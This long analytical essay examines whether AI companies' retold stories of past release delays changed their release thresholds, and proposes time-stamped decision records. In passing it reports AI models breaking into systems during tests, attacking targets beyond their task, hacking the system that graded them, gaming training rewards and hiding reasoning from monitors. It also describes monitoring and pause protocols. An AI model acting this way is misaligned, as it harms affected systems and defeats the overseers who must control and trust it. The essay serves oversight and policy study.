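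Amodei gave a similar account six months later. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them.

The main reason for the delay stayed the same, but Amodei put more emphasis on what Anthropic had given up. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. By October, he was presenting the restriction as evidence of Anthropic's character, as well as the security measure described in April.

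Other people soon exaggerated how much Anthropic had given up. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, first gave Amodei's estimate correctly, as a substantial part of a lead of several months. It later said Anthropic had itself thrown away a full four months' lead. It also described a single finished model that the company had held back. Amodei wrote about a class of models, so Anthropic may not have released in June exactly what it had in February.

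This delay more plausibly did some good than the 2022 one, because the partners could look for flaws and repair them before most attackers had a comparable tool. Constantin reported that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If no competitor had come close much earlier, the four-month delay fell within the period when a head start was useful. Researchers would need to know how many serious flaws the partners fixed before June, and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found, to estimate how useful it was.

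The delay was mainly meant to stop people from misusing the models, and it offered less protection against what a model might do on its own initiative. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, the month after the general release, during a test for which UK AISI had turned off the usual cyber safeguards. The incident therefore does not show that those safeguards were inadequate. But a manager who remembers only that Anthropic waited until Mythos was safe would overestimate what the delay achieved.

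It is also unclear how much of the sacrifice was voluntary. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot in Amodei's examples, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced it to do so in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. A company with little concern for safety might still have delayed a model skilled at hacking because it feared lawsuits or new regulation.

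The delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety if an ordinary company would have been unlikely to wait. Suppose a company strongly committed to safety would delay a model like Mythos 90% of the time, and an ordinary company 60% of the time. Learning of the delay then multiplies the odds that Anthropic is strongly committed by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If an ordinary company would wait only 10% of the time, the odds rise ninefold. Saying that a company lost something by waiting does not distinguish these cases, because an ordinary company may also accept a loss to avoid a larger one.

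### Nine sacrifices and nine complaints

Amodei's October post was a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. The press had just published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been sharing with Congress. On 19 October Calvin criticized the company's response to the backlash and asked, in effect, what kind of company it was, listing nine things it had done. Amodei answered on 21 October with his own list of nine things.

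Besides the Mythos delay, Amodei cited Anthropic's support for SB 53, the California safety law, and its strict safeguards against biological misuse, which competitors sometimes used as a selling point against Anthropic. He also listed an essay on AI policy, a clash with the US Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed reports on its models, and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

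Mowshowitz sets out Calvin's list in full and summarizes Amodei's response to it.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's response |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called on the industry to slow down |
| Dropping its commitment to slow or stop alone if it could not show that risks were under control; adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
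| A letter to Congress that played down Claude's hacking incidents; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

In its letter to Congress, Anthropic gave a disputed account of Claude's break-ins during tests, describing them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back this statement. A legislator who read only the letter would have had reason to ask for better test networks but little reason to worry about the model.

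Amodei's admission became milder as others repeated it. He agreed that some of Calvin's examples "were mistakes by Anthropic". The summary above Constantin's article says he conceded that the company could have handled "some of the criticism" better, which would mean only that it responded badly to critics.

Neither list is a fair sample of Anthropic's conduct. A company of its size makes so many decisions each year that one could probably find nine good and nine bad ones whatever its overall record. The entries are also too different to offset one another, since nobody can say how many months of delaying Mythos would make up for a bill that weakened state law.

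Calvin suggested a better test, which 凤凰网 repeated. He argued that Anthropic's employees would have condemned OpenAI if it had done the same nine things. Imagining a different company behind a decision is a good way to keep the real company's reputation from affecting the verdict, and it also works on Amodei's list. Anyone who counts the Mythos delay as proof of Anthropic's sincerity should give OpenAI similar credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

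### What Anthropic told investors

Five days after Amodei's post, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before selling shares to the US public. Investors can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in such a filing, and an honest mistake is generally no defense for the company. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to be accurate in the filing than in a podcast. However, the cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgment on the filing's accuracy.

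On that cover, Anthropic describes its commitment to safety in terms of its duties and structure, and does not mention past sacrifices. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

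In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. His ten main takeaways include neither the 2022 decision nor the Mythos delay, but he wrote them for people who already knew Anthropic well.

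If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic stressed its sacrifices to critics and played them down to investors within the same week. Both accounts could still be accurate. Critics wanted to know whether the company would give up money for safety, while investors might pay less for its shares if they thought it would. Anthropic was also still revising the filing. In early November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended version had new text about AI safety.

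The 2022 story still appeared in coverage of the sale. The introduction to Singh's article recalls that the founders kept Claude private for fear of starting a race, and adds that they have told investors there is one decision they are "prepared to make all over again". It does not identify the decision. A reader who stops there will probably assume it is the one in the headline, which calls Anthropic the company that let ChatGPT go first.

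Legal liability can help verify only part of these stories. A court could examine files to find out whether Anthropic had a Mythos-class model in February 2026. It could not establish whether the world gained a few months in 2022, because that depends on what would have happened if Claude had come out first. The law is also meant to protect people who buy the shares, so it gives a company less reason to correct a flattering story that doesn't affect the shares' value.

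### Does the record bind Anthropic or excuse it?

There is a good case that telling these stories makes Anthropic more careful. The company has told employees, customers and governments that it holds back dangerous models, and it would lose credibility if it knowingly released one. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Amodei more because Anthropic had withheld Claude, which gave the company a reputation to protect. Calvin's complaints were embarrassing largely because Anthropic had claimed a higher standard than its competitors. Amodei has continued to claim that standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers hold it back, by choice or because the law requires it, if they see signs of trouble.

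The Mythos delay is some evidence that the 2022 precedent still mattered. Anthropic again withheld a powerful model, even though it had grown enormously and had much more to lose by waiting. But it may have done so without anyone thinking of 2022, since the danger from Mythos was more concrete and the safeguards were not ready.

The other possibility is that the company treats its past caution as offsetting later risks. Amodei reasoned this way in part of his reply, when he argued that Anthropic's costly choices "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list. Weighing good decisions against bad ones is a reasonable way to judge whether a company is trustworthy, but a poor way to judge a particular risk. For example, holding Mythos back for four months does not make it safer for Claude to lead a quarter of AI development tasks.

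By November 2026 fewer people were willing to give Anthropic that credit. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a company losing allies who had helped build it. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nobel and Turing prize winners had signed a statement against Anthropic before the share sale, as had Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of developing AI faster.

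Both readings are probably partly right, because the two decisions set a narrower precedent than the stories suggest. In each case Anthropic delayed a release by months when it believed it was at or near the front of the field. Neither decision required it to stop developing stronger models, and neither shows what it would do if waiting meant falling well behind. Its more recent statements suggest it would not wait. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicates in the filing that it will not slow the development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too. An employee could reasonably cite Claude and Mythos as precedents for postponing a launch until the safeguards are ready, but neither story offers much support for stopping the training of a more powerful model while competitors continue.

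## Have these stories changed when AI companies release models?

If a company retells a story about its past caution and also changes its release rules, that is weak evidence on its own that the story caused the change. A manager can cite an old decision after making up their mind about the new one, and a company can take pride in its past caution for years without acting on it.

### What would count as evidence

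A convincing case that an account moved a release threshold would have four features:

- *The account came first.* If it appeared only after the threshold moved, it is more likely a justification than a cause.
- *The decision cites it.* The best evidence would be notes or messages from the time, because people often explain their motives differently afterward.
- *Companies with different stories acted differently.* They would also need to have faced similar conditions.
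- *Rival explanations fall short.* Competition, new evidence of danger, better safeguards, or pressure from staff and governments would not have produced the same change.

The comparison between companies is especially useful because it does not depend on what anyone says about their motives. In principle,

effect of the story ≈ (change in threshold where the account changed) − (change where it did not)

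Suppose OpenAI loosens a rule after it starts to describe its GPT-2 decision as excessive caution, and Anthropic, still proud of its own restraint, loosens a similar rule just as much. Then something that affected both companies probably explains the change.

This can only be a rough guide for AI companies, because there are few of them, they mostly state their thresholds in words instead of numbers, and they influence each other. In the second part of his essay on pacing AI, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies then almost always became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one company's story about itself can change a competitor's behavior, and a comparison between the two would understate the story's effect.

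### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and speed up its reviews. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March.

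The story that Google had lost its lead through caution was therefore circulating among employees before the reported change, but only weeks before. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest public version later, in March. It explained how Google's caution had given Microsoft an opening, and described two researchers who had left after executives declined to release their chatbot.

Competition from ChatGPT is enough to explain why Google hurried, but it does not fully explain why Google accepted more risk, since it could also have added staff or dropped other projects. The story that Google fell behind because it was too cautious with LaMDA may have influenced that choice. Managers who believed it would naturally have looked to cut safety reviews, whereas managers who blamed poor product management would have looked for a different fix. This influence is plausible but unproven, because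 public reports do not reveal how Google's executives reached the decision.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI issued a new version of its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, about six weeks after it had described the GPT-2 decision as outsized caution. The framework covers models' ability to help make biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and improve AI itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could open a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

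An exception in a section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could then consider lowering its safeguards to any level above 60%. The competitor could not use the same clause to go below 60%, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. If every company had this clause, standards could fall toward those of the least careful developer, but the clause would not justify going below them.

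The GPT-2 retelling came before the clause, but there is little sign that it led OpenAI to add it. OpenAI gave four reasons for updating the framework: models that would soon need stronger safeguards, more frequent releases, a growing number of labs, and more experience with safety frameworks. It did not mention GPT-2. Anthropic had also added a similar exception to its own policy in October 2024, while speaking much more proudly about holding models back.

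One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing a larger GPT-2 in 2019 was that others could already build something similar. The clause turns that reason into a rule, so it is closer to OpenAI's reasoning at the time than to its later account, which left that reason out.

The story is more likely to have influenced another change in the framework. The 2023 version tracked models' ability to persuade people, which is close to the danger of machine-written propaganda that worried OpenAI about GPT-2. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI may well have done this because it had come to see its old fear of propaganda as excessive. But it also published five criteria for the dangers it tracks, including that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion arguably fails that criterion even if the fears about GPT-2 were reasonable.

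The framework also does not impose the burden of proof that Brundage feared. In a footnote, OpenAI called past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but accepted that new risks might require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". That is close to what Brundage wanted. So the link between the retold story and the rival clause is weak.

### Anthropic's new condition for waiting

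In late February 2026, Anthropic revised its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), which relies on reporting by Axios, quotes a new condition on the company's promise to delay dangerous models. Earlier versions also had exceptions, but they were much narrower.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What could release it from the promise |
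|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training or delay releases whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent |
| October 2024 | To have stronger safeguards in place when a model passed a capability threshold | Another developer passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little to the risk |
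| February 2026 | To delay models that could pose a catastrophic risk | No longer believing that it has "a significant lead" |

In the 2024 version, the exception depended on a competitor behaving dangerously. The quoted 2026 wording requires only that a competitor be close behind, even if that competitor is careful.

Amodei later defended the change by saying Anthropic needed flexibility. The usual argument for flexibility is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will develop the most advanced models. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the AI companies had created the race they were using as an excuse, because they had resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law. Both arguments could be right, since a company may have helped start a race and still be unable to end it by stopping.

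The new condition would be weak even if every company adopted it. At most one developer can have a significant lead, so all the others could proceed, and in a close race nobody would have to wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Unless a lead of a few months counts as significant, the promise would seldom apply.

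Anthropic nevertheless did not immediately become bolder. It first had Mythos-class models in the month it revised the policy, believed it was several months ahead, and did not release them to the public until June. A researcher who looked only at the policy would conclude that Anthropic had lowered its threshold, but the releases alone might suggest the opposite.

The rule closely resembles Anthropic's story about 2022, in which the company kept Claude private while it was ahead of its rivals and released the model after that lead had narrowed. Of the rules considered here, this one looks most like a written precedent. But competition also explains it, and no public evidence shows that the people who drafted the policy had Claude in mind. OpenAI tells nearly the opposite story about its past, yet it had also made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals. The 2022 decision may have influenced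 the exception's wording, but Anthropic probably would have wanted an exception anyway.

### The turn toward caution in late 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

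OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for the slowdown it announced on 18 August. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. When its new monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof now falls on those who want to continue, whereas the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had to show that it was unsafe.

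In deciding what to do about Astra, OpenAI drew on its past more through a written rule than a story. Its first announcement cited its Preparedness Framework and said that it had published the original in December 2023, well before models approached such abilities, to plan for when they did. OpenAI had therefore set the threshold before it knew which model would reach it or what it would lose by delaying. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was its first to reach Critical and needed stronger safeguards.

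The rule still left OpenAI a lot of discretion. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. In August OpenAI was still defining and introducing security requirements. It allowed some Astra training under the new controls and kept a significant number of other tasks paused. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when Astra reached the Critical threshold and whether the new requirements were adequate, both of which OpenAI judged itself.

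OpenAI then decided to rewrite the framework, most of which still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's next steps mostly added requirements, although a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to bind it deserves suspicion. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. It had learned from the July incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

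Some evidence also suggests that AI companies have not steadily grown more cautious. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Amodei's account of the 2023 pause letter

Anthropic had no breach as serious as OpenAI's, so its change of position is a better test of whether an account of an event can affect a company that did not experience it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded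 them.

Amodei had to explain why he had not supported slowing down earlier. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Amodei wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation lets him treat the old decision as correct without treating it as a precedent. Anyone who cites 2023 against a slowdown in 2026 has to explain why the weakness of the earlier models does not matter.

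The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his account of Claude. In February he had said that by keeping Claude private in 2022, Anthropic had probably given the world a few more months. The models of 2022 were weaker still, so researchers could have learned even less from them. Those months would be valuable mainly if they delayed everything that followed, leaving more time now. But a pause in 2023 could have done the same. Someone could defend both positions by arguing that after a formal pause, developers would have caught up quickly using the chips they had accumulated. Without such an argument, he is judging the two delays by different standards.

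Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident probably mattered more. He warned that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. His account presents a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. In experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, this kind of description made people more careful.

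### What did the companies change, and why?

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He also announced an experimental rule that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve its successors. These steps go further than the Claude and Mythos delays, which postponed releases while development continued, but they are small. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

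According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the training delay, so it is hard to attribute the delay directly to the Hugging Face story. The story could still have made a precaution seem more urgent, but the reasons Amodei gave would justify the delay without it.

Other explanations fit the order of events at least as well. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* shows that by June, the month before the incident, the company already wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Staff at several companies then signed a statement, reported in July by Fortune (2026), that asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Amodei's September essay came days after an employee had quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO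 Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Given the essay's length, he may have started it before the resignation, but the resignation gave him another reason to publish it.

New evidence is the most important rival explanation. Mowshowitz, who works for neither company, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he would have called a forced slowdown premature until the Hugging Face hack, so he reconsidered without needing a company to reinterpret its history. Employees' doubts likewise seem to rest mainly on what they see in current models. Those who spoke to Mills for *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) worried that more capable models game their training rewards and can hide their reasoning from human monitors. Some thought companies should stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its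 releases.

The July incident has a stronger link to the new rules than any older story does. It happened before the rules changed, and OpenAI repeatedly cited it when explaining the changes. But the facts came out together with an alarming description of them, so nobody can tell how much the description added. The case for the story's influence would be much stronger if another company had learned the same facts from a calmer account and changed nothing. The retold histories of GPT-2 and the first Claude explain little of OpenAI's shift. The company became more cautious despite having described its best-known delay as excessive.

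The new decisions are already producing new stories. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the same statement, the company said that pausing its training and evaluations had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. OpenAI now has a story much like Anthropic's, in which the company held back to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's story came after its decision to pause, so it can't have caused that decision, but a manager could cite it in the next argument about whether to wait.

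### Are AI companies repeating NASA's mistake?

This test could miss a gradual shift, because no single decision would need to cite a story. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that such a shift is under way. They draw on *Challenger* and two other disasters to identify four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organizational structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and weakened independent oversight.

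At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had grown used to handling minor problems with informal workarounds. Neither their training nor their habits had prepared them for a valve that stuck open while instruments gave conflicting readings. Boeing engineers designed 737 MAX software to push the aircraft's nose down only in rare situations. They later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that Federal Aviation Administration managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the regulator.

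Barkett and colleagues see the same causes in AI companies, which compete intensely and mostly write and enforce their own safety policies. They argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe expands what companies implicitly accept as safe for the next. If so, a company could complete every required check and still accept more risk each year.

This is an argument by analogy. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and they note that organizations that have not failed withhold such records. But their strongest claim about AI, that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA, is unsupported. Vaughan based her account on NASA's internal records, and nobody has published comparable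 evidence from an AI company.

The public record is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI attributed its clean record to its models' limitations and warned that future models would need real safeguards, which is nearly the opposite of false assurance. Its 30-minute rule also puts the burden on those who want to continue. But OpenAI also left a model unmonitored because it underestimated the model's abilities. The clearest documented example of the pattern Barkett and colleagues describe comes from a government body, UK AISI, which applied its old judgment about internet access to more capable models.

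They recommend treating past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation. The requirement for fresh evidence is the more important part. NASA's reviewers could keep accepting O-ring damage because they had accepted it before, without needing to believe that earlier flights had proved the O-rings safe. An AI company could avoid calling its past releases proof and still make the same mistake, unless someone has to show that the new model is safe without relying on the last one.

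## How can a company keep an accurate record of its release decisions?

Nobody outside an AI company can trace how its idea of acceptable risk has changed, because the relevant documents are private or were never written. Vaughan could correct the official account of *Challenger* only because NASA had documented each decision to fly.

A company can help later readers by writing a *decision record* at the time of each decision, with the evidence, the options, the reasons and any dissent. Two or three pages, with links to the test results, would probably be enough for most releases.

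### What to write down

The record should start with the threshold in force, copied word for word. Companies revise their safety policies, so a link may lead to a newer rule two years later. The old wording also lets reviewers measure drift from a fixed point instead of comparing each risk only with the last one they accepted.

The record should next list the evidence available on the day of the decision. Students in Fischhoff's study changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they thought they knew the outcome, so anyone who reconstructs the evidence afterward will tend to choose facts that fit the outcome. The list should include tests that nobody ran. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o, and noting that would have made the model's good scores less reassuring.

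Forecasts should state the harm, the period and the probability. "Serious misuse is unlikely" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in four, and someone retelling the decision can pick whichever suits the story. "A 6% chance of a break-in costing over $1 million within 90 days" is much harder to reinterpret. The forecasters should write down their estimates before they hear each other's, and the record should include the range, since an average of 6% doesn't show whether one person estimated 20%.

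It is almost impossible to judge a single forecast right or wrong, but a company can check many forecasts together. Suppose it files 40 release records, each with a forecast 5% chance of serious harm. If the forecasts are correct and the harms are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Forty releases without serious harm would therefore be weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. After 100 such releases, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the company would have good reason to think the forecasts were too high, provided that it would have noticed the harms.

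The record should also list the options the decision-makers rejected and why. Retelling tends to reduce a decision to two choices. Many people remember the GPT-2 decision as a choice between releasing the model and withholding it, although OpenAI published a small version on the first day.

Dissenters should write their own objections, since contradictory data tended to disappear from NASA's launch reviews as others summarized it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and allow the objections to reach someone outside the management chain that wants to ship. The written answer shows later readers whether the decision-makers understood the objection. The record should give the same space to people who wanted to release sooner, because their forecasts may turn out to be better.

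The record should name the person who decided and distinguish that person from those who only gave advice. Otherwise no one may be accountable, as in NASA's launch reviews.

The last two parts of the record are the conditions that would change the decision and the date for reviewing it. Writing the conditions in advance makes it harder to treat any result as a success, which was a weakness of OpenAI's July 2026 account of its paused model. A review date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent because everyone forgot about it. Barkett and colleagues also suggest a *pre-mortem*, in which people imagine that a release has failed and work out the chain of decisions that could have led there. That would be a good way to find conditions to record.

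### Fixing the date and the wording

A company can prove that a record existed by a certain date without publishing it. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly create another file with the same hash. The company sends the hash to an outside time-stamping service and keeps the file. Years later, anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the time-stamped one.

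This leaves a loophole. A company could time-stamp one record that predicts harm and another that predicts none, then produce whichever looks better. It can close much of the loophole by numbering its records and linking each to the one before:

*h*ₙ = *H*(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the string for record *n*. Each string depends on all the earlier records, so replacing record 12 would change the string for record 13 and every later one. An outsider who holds the strings would notice the change. The strings can't show whether a record was honest or whether the company made a decision without recording it. An outsider could, however, look for missing records by comparing the numbered list with the company's releases.

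Researchers use dated records for a similar reason. Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, studied whether the US Federal Reserve's discussions help to predict economic growth. Before making any forecasts, they fixed their measures and main tests in dated records. They then reported every planned test, including one that failed, and labeled anything they added later.

A company should correct honest mistakes in its records with dated notes and keep the original. Anthropic does part of this with its system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April and lists changes made on 8 April. One change removed a quote that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. The note does not repeat the quote, so a reader needs the earlier file to see it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) even listed the typos it had fixed.

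Change notes are most useful when the changes affect the evidence. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic noted that it had replaced incorrect results from one coding test, and that it had already published the correct ones in another document in August 2025. Without the note, someone comparing an old quotation with the new card might suspect a misquotation. OpenAI's page about GPT-2 has no note explaining why two wordings of its account are in circulation, so its readers face that problem.

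In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed that software teams keep short, numbered records of important design choices, each giving the context, the decision and its consequences. If a team later reverses a decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, but doesn't delete it. An AI company could record its release decisions the same way, though it would need to add forecasts and dissent to the format.

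Lessons should be kept in a separate document from the decision record. People can reasonably revise what they learn from a decision, but the facts available on the day do not change. If both are on one page, someone who later updates the lesson may also tidy up the facts. A lessons document should have its own date and author, and cite the number of the decision record. If two people draw opposite lessons from the same record, a reader can then compare both with the evidence. Post-incident reviews should be kept with the lessons, because their writers know how events turned out.

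### An invented release

Suppose a company has built Heron, a model that can work on computer networks. Its record might look like this:

| Part | Entry on 12 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Threshold in force | Policy version 2.1: "If a model passes more than 20% of the intrusion tests, we will not release it generally unless safeguards block at least 95% of harmful requests." |
| Evidence | Heron passed 62 of 200 intrusion tests (31%). Safeguards blocked 462 of 500 harmful requests (92.4%). Nobody tested tasks longer than eight hours. |
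| Forecast | Chance that someone uses Heron in a break-in costing over $1 million within 90 days: 6% after a general release (estimates ranged from 2% to 15%), 1% after a limited one |
| Decision | Six weeks of access for 300 vetted customers |
| Options rejected | General release now, because the safeguards fail the threshold; no outside access, because vetted customers add little risk and may find faults |
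| Dissent | Security engineer: "We have no idea what it does after eight hours. I wouldn't give it to anyone yet." Sales director: "We could lose two big customers over 13 requests." |
| Reply | Sessions will end after eight hours. The 95% limit applies whatever it costs in sales. |
| Who decided | The chief executive, advised by a safety board that voted 4 to 2 in favor |
| What would change the decision | General release if safeguards block at least 475 of 500 new harmful requests; withdrawal after any confirmed break-in |
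| Review date | 23 April 2027 |

At the review, improved safeguards block 484 of 500 new requests. The company releases Heron to everyone a week later and learns of no serious break-in over the next 90 days. It adds these results in a dated note.

Two years later, a manager who wants to release Heron 5 tells a meeting, "We sat on the first Heron for weeks over a theoretical risk, and nothing happened." A newcomer looks up the record and finds that 300 customers were using Heron during those weeks, and that the company delayed the release because the safeguards had fallen 13 requests short of a written limit.

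The 6% forecast was for a general release without the improved safeguards. That release never took place, so the forecast isn't refuted by the fact that nobody reported a serious break-in after the company improved them. Even if the company had gone ahead without the improvements, a 6% forecast implies a 94% chance that nothing would happen. For the same reason, a colleague who claims that the company "caught a dangerous model just in time" is going beyond the evidence.

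The newcomer can then ask whether the old reason applies to Heron 5. If its safeguards block 97% of harmful requests, the 2027 delay is not a reason to delay again. But if the policy now requires only 90%, the original Heron would have passed on the day the company held it back, so the newcomer learns that the company has since loosened the requirement. The company may have had a good reason, and someone at the meeting should be able to point to where it is recorded.

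The record can't settle whether the six weeks prevented any harm. It does keep that uncertainty from hiding inside a confident story.

### NASA's unread lessons

A file helps only if people open it, and NASA's experience is discouraging. Since the mid-1990s the agency has kept an online database of lessons from its projects. In 2001 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed all of NASA's program and project managers. GAO's *NASA* (2002) found that 23% had submitted a lesson in the previous two years and 43% had not. Although managers were required to consult the database, 27% had not known about it before the survey.

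The database then held more than 900 lessons, and NASA did not check whether old ones still applied. One official said it had taken about two weeks to go through them. Managers preferred project reviews and conversations with colleagues. Some also hesitated to report what had gone wrong, for fear of looking like bad managers. In October 2002 someone added an entry about the failure to record lessons, NASA's *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002).

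Ten years later, auditors found that little had improved. NASA's Office of Inspector General questioned the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011 for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Sixteen had used the database, 12 had contributed to it and only six called it useful. One manager had found nothing of value in it but could say "that we had checked this box."

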